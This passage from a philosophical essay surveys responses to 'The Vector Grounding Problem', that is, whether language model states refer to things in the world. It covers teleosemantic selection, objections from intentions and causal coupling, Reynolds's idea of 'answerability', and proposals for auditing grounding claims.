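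Teleosemantics faces a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at both flies and small pellets. The usual view is that the frog's state represents flies, because catching flies fed its ancestors and catching pellets did not. That solution doesn't work for the 50 false answers because, unlike the pellets, they earned a reward.

The best defence is that the facts explain most of the raters' beliefs, as they do for beliefs about capital cities. This defence is weaker where the raters' mistakes follow a pattern that the model could learn from text, such as a popular myth. To look for the difference, experimenters could alter a state inside the model and check whether its answers follow the truth or popular belief on questions where the two differ. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer checks. This reduces the dependence on raters' beliefs,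 but only in domains that allow such checks.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call traditional worries about the exact content of a state misguided because they think theories of content should be judged as scientific explanations. That seems to dismiss the worry too quickly here. If the states turned out to track raters' approval, they would still be about something outside the text, since raters' opinions are part of the world. But a state that seemed to be about uranium would be about what raters think of uranium, which is not the conclusion Coelho Mollo and Millière want.

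The developers' aims could instead determine the function. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025), which also draws on Millikan, argues that a language model has the function of producing true sentences relevant to a query because its designers intended it to. The 50 false answers would then count as failures even though training rewarded them. But the standard of correctness would come from the designers' intentions rather than from what training selected, so the model's meaning would again depend on other minds.

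### Frogs, raters and Mars

Florin Cojocariu, a master's student at the University of Bucharest, objects to the use of teleosemantics itself. His article, *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, examines the second condition in more detail than most of the criticism does. It appeared in a journal issue dated 2023, but it cites a preprint from February 2026 and responds to the 2025 version of "The Vector Grounding Problem".

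Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures without language, such as frogs and bees. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, so the animal whose states acquire content also suffers from its own errors. A language model doesn't bear the consequences of its errors in this way, on his view, because training selects for acceptable text and the raters supply the connection to the world. He also distinguishes causal coupling from causal ancestry. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly and stops firing when the fly is gone, whereas fires are only distant causes of a model's states about fire.

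A theory developed for frogs may still apply elsewhere, so Cojocariu needs some feature of frogs that the theory relies on and that models lack. He offers two. The first is that the standard of success must be the system's own. This looks wrong, because a sniffer dog's trained response is plausibly about explosives, even though the dog gains nothing from explosives as such and its handler decides what earns a treat. The second is that the system must be coupled to what it represents. This is a more serious objection, because the dog can smell the explosives and the model can't. But nobody's thoughts about Aristotle are coupled to Aristotle, so a state can have content without being coupled to what it is about. Cojocariu could still require that a system be coupled to *something*, which brings the dispute back to Harnad's 1,000 words.

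Cojocariu's most vivid example undermines his objection. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a language model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. That map still represents Earth, even though it is useless on Mars. A settler who had slept through the journey might give the same bad advice, and that wouldn't show that the settler's words represent nothing.

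### Which bat?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even when the most reasonable interpretation available to her audience is different.

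They extend the point to all words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect her marks to the conventions of one of them. They don't require a conscious decision. Sita has an implicit intention as long as a thought involving her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". They hold that when a model writes the same sentence, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. In their view, readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

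Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. As Grindrod explains, each later layer replaces a word's vector with a weighted sum that draws on the words around it. In a simplified example, the first number in a vector stands for animals, the second stands for sport, and "bat" starts as (1, 1). If "cave" is (3, 0) and gets half the weight, "bat" becomes (2, 0.5). If "cricket" is (0, 3) and gets half the weight instead, "bat" becomes (0.5, 2). The model can therefore distinguish the two meanings wherever the context does. When it answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, a state linked to the animal helps explain why it uses the word, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye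 require of Sita. They could still deny that the state is about animals, but the two conditions are meant to answer that question.

Critics also argue that prediction involves only statistics about tokens. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea replies that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. So we can't conclude that a model lacks intentions just because a description of its parts doesn't mention any. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that models have them.

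Others, among them Koch, deny that reference needs intentions that models lack. Pepp defends this position in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), which starts from Keith Donnellan's and Saul Kripke's criticisms of the theory that names refer through descriptions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Pepp, Lederman and Mahowald the view that a model's words have derived meaning, much as a photocopy's words do. They reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Carson meant, whereas a model composes sentences that nobody meant. They also appeal to Kripke's requirement that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

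Grindrod, following the philosopher Emma Borg, usefully replies that intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention without being necessary each time someone follows it. That seems plausible for "uranium" but less so for "bat", where two conventions share a spelling and something has to determine which one applies. Context often does, but where it doesn't, as when a model writes the sentence about the window with no preceding text, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be right that there is no fact about which convention applies. This would limit what some outputs mean but leave open whether the model has states about animals.

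### What reference is for

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. If it is meant to explain why models succeed, he suspects they might succeed just as well without it. He calls referential grounding a myth because pointing at a cat and saying "cat" connects the word only to an internal representation of the cat, which keeps changing. He concludes that words get their meaning from their relations to the rest of a body of text, and that language models do understand language.

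The objection to pointing does not apply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who make much the same complaint about sensorimotor grounding and rely on causal history and selection instead. The question about the purpose of grounding is harder to dismiss, because they state in their reply to Grindrod that grounding is not meant to explain impressive performance, and their thought experiments about models with identical parameters imply that grounding makes no difference to behaviour.

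Content adds a standard for error that doesn't depend on a reader. By that standard, a tuned model that gives the wrong capital has made a mistake, whereas a duplicate that arose by chance has only produced a sentence that readers would call false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding, though probably not enough for it. Havlík would ask why understanding needs that step at all, and "The Vector Grounding Problem" doesn't argue that it does.

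## How have philosophers and language researchers used the paper since?

Some authors cite "The Vector Grounding Problem" only as the source of the name for its question. Others borrow its distinctions between kinds of grounding, and a few, mostly philosophers, take up its positive account of how a state comes to represent something. Language researchers appear to have cited this account more than they have tested it.

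### The question without the answer

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, cite the 2023 version once, to show that Harnad's worry persists for machine learning. Here, "the vector grounding problem" stands for the sceptical worry, although Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models escape it. Ramidi and Scharp then propose their own solution without discussing the paper's.

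Ramidi and Scharp survey evidence that networks trained separately on text, images, sound or brain recordings arrange things in similar ways. In one experiment they describe, researchers matched a vision model's categories to a language model's using only the similarities within each model, without any paired examples. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of the images in a ten-category benchmark, against 10 per cent for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp think the match has a common cause: things that occur together in people's experience also occur together in what people write and photograph. They suggest that a causal link of this sort is all a model's words need to have meaning.

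Ramidi and Scharp's account roughly keeps the paper's information condition without its selection condition, so it has the usual difficulty explaining error. In their example, "dragon" is near "serpent" and "monster" in English, and its Portuguese counterpart has the same neighbours, so a word can evidently share in the common structure and refer to nothing. Ramidi and Scharp can reply that real animals, unlike dragons, helped to cause the texts about them. But the frequent pairing of "bull" with "red" also has causes in the world, and their account has difficulty explaining why a model that concludes bulls hate red is mistaken.

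Millière and Buckner's survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), cites the paper under linguistic meaning for the problem that motivates sceptics, and under mental representation for its positive account. Since Millière co-wrote both works, the survey shows how he now places the argument rather than how much it has influenced anyone else. He and Buckner treat preference tuning as the main way models acquire states that represent the world. They move the argument based on pre-training to an endnote, where they call it more speculative. They also report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent procedure for tracking the board.

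The survey also describes a way to look for misrepresentation inside a model. Suppose a model uses a plural verb after a singular subject, and experimenters probe the relevant internal state and read it as "plural". If changing only that state to "singular" makes the model produce the right verb, this is evidence that the state was wrong about the subject and caused the error. The same method could in principle apply to a wrong answer about a capital city. Millière and Buckner add that the method works only once a theory of content has supplied the standard of correctness, so it can't show by itself that the selection condition is the right one.

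The survey cites the 2025 preprint, and Ramidi and Scharp cite the 2023 one, so a citation count for the 2026 journal article alone would miss both citations.

### Reference without a single hook

Rhee (2026), a physicist at Sungkyunkwan University, adopts more of the paper in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepting the shift from symbols to vectors and the distinctions between kinds of grounding. But Rhee objects to the picture of a word or representation "hooking onto" an object, because nobody can inspect such a hook in another person's mind. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can tell the French city from Paris, Texas, accepts correction if she calls Paris the capital of Germany, and recognises the city under a new description. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile.

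If a model has anything similar, it must take the form of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums, *yᵢ* = Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼxⱼ*, so the weight *Wᵢⱼ* is how much the output *yᵢ* changes when the input *xⱼ* increases by one. No single weight means "Paris". Rhee claims that training spreads the relations people have expressed in language across very many weights, which then affect what the model computes.

The training rule helps explain how one set of weights can serve several profiles. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The penalty changes with each possible token's score at a rate equal to that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives the correct token, "France", a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The rates are −0.4 and +0.1, so training pushes the score of "France"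 up four times as hard as it pushes "Texas" down. Training on a passage about Paris, Texas, changes other scores. Over many passages, training shapes the weights to produce different continuations of "Paris" in different contexts.

Rhee's evidence comes from experiments that intervene on models. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model's responses turned towards the bridge in different contexts. The model receives the name as several tokens, so it must have combined them into something that works as a unit. Other researchers found individual neurons in BERT that contribute to stating particular facts. Rhee thinks these neurons matter because differently worded prompts can draw out the same fact, which is hard to explain as sensitivity to a fixed phrase.

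It is less clear that Rhee's account corrects Coelho Mollo and Millière. They assign content to vectors, which are already spread over many numbers, and neither of their conditions requires one token for each object. Rhee's account works better as an addition to theirs that identifies where in a model the inherited information is located. It also lacks a way to determine which activations are mistakes, which their selection condition was meant to provide. Rhee explains many false answers as the activation of an inappropriate profile. Among people, other speakers' corrections help determine what counts as inappropriate, but nothing does this in Rhee's causal chain, which runs from the world through human practice and text to the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière would appeal to selected function, which Rhee summarises but doesn't use. The Golden Gate experiment can't establish that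 function either because, like the interventions on Othello-GPT, it doesn't show why training kept the pattern.

Rhee's conclusion is also more cautious than the paper's. Rhee holds that if language models refer to anything at all, their reference is "derivative" and comes from human dealings with the world.

### Content without correction

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, grants that a model's states may have content but argues that this implies very little about the model's ability to catch mistakes. Suppose a country moves its capital the day after a model's training ends. A state whose function is to track seats of government now misrepresents the country, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account allows, but nothing in the model detects the change.

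Reynolds contrasts a model that writes a citation purely from the pattern of other citations with one that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. The citation may be correct, but no catalogue or library record had any part in producing it. In the coding case, a new mistake can change what the model writes next. A model that writes the function once and stops gets no such feedback, even if the code happens to work.

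The difference is whether an error could be discovered and corrected, not what the sentence says. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true under the same conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model for which 3.2 is a typical number in such reports. A text-only model does benefit from past corrections, since the people who wrote its training text had often checked their claims against the facts. Reynolds calls the lasting effect of those corrections "derivative answerability" and reserves "live answerability" for a current route by which a new discrepancy can affect the output.

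Repairing new errors takes more than such a route. Reynolds sets out five requirements, which apply to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and people who can still affect the answer:

- The relevant facts reach the arrangement.
- It can register a mismatch against some standard.
- The check does not simply repeat the original mistake.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a change.
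- The change comes in time and is an improvement.

A thermometer with an independent monitor fails the last requirement if everyone ignores the monitor's correct alerts. Asking a model the same question ten times and taking the most common answer isn't an independent check, because the answers may share a mistake.

Training can meet all five requirements and still leave the finished model unable to correct itself. When developers train a model on programming problems with automatic tests, the tests detect errors and training changes the model in response. Once training ends, the model keeps the skill but no longer has the tests to detect its errors. A user who points out a mistake may get a better answer in that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

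Reynolds's view seems to narrow Cojocariu's objection about causal coupling, because it holds that a system needs live contact with the world to repair its errors, but that a state can have content without such contact. The view also makes grounding less useful for explaining what models can do, as Havlík suspected. Selected function can determine that an answer is wrong, but whether the error is detected depends on other parts of the system.

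Reynolds derives predictions from the distinction. Giving a model access to records should reduce invented quotations and author lists, but do less for questions that need a new measurement. Image input should help models recognise objects but leave calibrated measurement about as fragile as before. A simpler account could predict some of this from how much relevant information each system receives. Reynolds accepts that the scheme has to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler account does, which has not yet been tested.

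### Auditing the selection condition

Work on evaluating AI systems builds more directly on the claim about preference tuning. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026), a revision of a December 2025 preprint, sets out how to check whether a system's symbols mean what someone says they mean. An auditor first declares which aspect of meaning is at issue and what would count as correct. The auditor then takes separate measurements, which include whether the system interprets single symbols correctly, whether it handles new combinations, and how much small disturbances change its interpretations.

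Quigley and Maynard draw on the paper's distinctions when they separate a representation's format (symbols, vectors or relations) from its connection to the world through perception and action. They also include a two-part test that resembles the selection condition. First, an internal mechanism must contribute to success now, which experimenters can measure as the success rate with the mechanism switched on minus the rate with it off. Second, training must have kept the mechanism *because* it contributed to that success.

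Quigley and Maynard's main demonstration is a simulated agent that follows two-word commands such as "red west", meaning the spot one step west of the red landmark. Two of the eight possible commands never appeared in training. The agent interpreted each individual word to within 0.1 of a step and carried out seven of the eight commands. It failed on "red west", one of the two commands missing from training, ending up 0.58 from the target when success required being within 0.5. Adding its own interpretations of "red" and "west" would have brought it close enough. When they disabled its use of the direction word, it failed all seven commands it had previously carried out, so the mechanism matters to its performance.

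They still leave its history "uncertified". Training might have kept the mechanism because it brought the agent closer to targets, whether or not the agent got within the required distance. An audit of word2vec, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector, reaches the same conclusion.

Quigley and Maynard apply the paper's claim to language models by asking whether feedback about success in the world helped to keep a particular mechanism. They don't test this. Neither of their audits covers a large language model, and they have not run the retraining experiments that could show whether feedback played that role. Ramidi and Scharp cite the paper only in passing, so its account remains untested.

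A test might tune one copy of a model on ratings that favour true answers and another on ratings that ignore truth, then compare their mechanisms. Finding the same state in the first copy would not be enough, because pre-training may already have produced it for predicting text. Quigley and Maynard warn more generally that a mechanism can survive the loss of one pressure because another maintains it. It would be more telling if the state gained influence over answers only in the copy rewarded for truth.

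Quigley and Maynard also raise a deeper difficulty, which is that selection ordinarily keeps some variants and discards others, whereas the usual training methods calculate an adjustment to a single set of weights. They ask anyone who says training is selection to identify the variants, though they don't conclude that it can't be selection. Some tuning procedures sample several answers and reinforce the better ones, which looks like selection among answers. But "The Vector Grounding Problem" requires selection among internal states, and it takes further argument to show that selecting among answers also selects among those states.

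### What the authors now ask

In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems that the first version of their paper barely covered. These are newer models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, trained on images, language, the robot's bodily position and records of its movements. Unlike in SayCan, some internal states in these models survive training because they help the robot act successfully. The two philosophers still don't think that reference requires a body, but the body does contribute to these models' history of selection. Harnad might also welcome these systems, for his own reasons.

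In a comment under the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how any of this differs from a simple industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide its behaviour successfully. The account probably allows that such a controller represents a temperature, for example, because it doesn't require a system to have a mind for its states to have content. But if even a simple controller can have grounded states, having them is a much less remarkable achievement.

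Software agents, which combine a language model with search, memory, tools and code, raise a problem about where content is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system or a loop of tool use over time. Suppose an agent saves a note about a faulty program and relies on it an hour later. The model's weights have a long training history, but the note is only an hour old and training never selected it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways. Reynolds's choice of the whole arrangement doesn't settle this, because it concerns which system can correct an error, not which part of that system represents anything.

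They also take seriously the idea that a model's content may be partly or wholly "alien", meaning that it doesn't match human concepts even though humans wrote the training text. Othello-GPT's division of discs into "mine" and "yours" is a mild example, though people have words for those. A model shaped by prediction and reward might track features that nobody has a word for. A state that is active whenever the model writes about dogs could then meet both of the paper's conditions without being about dogs.
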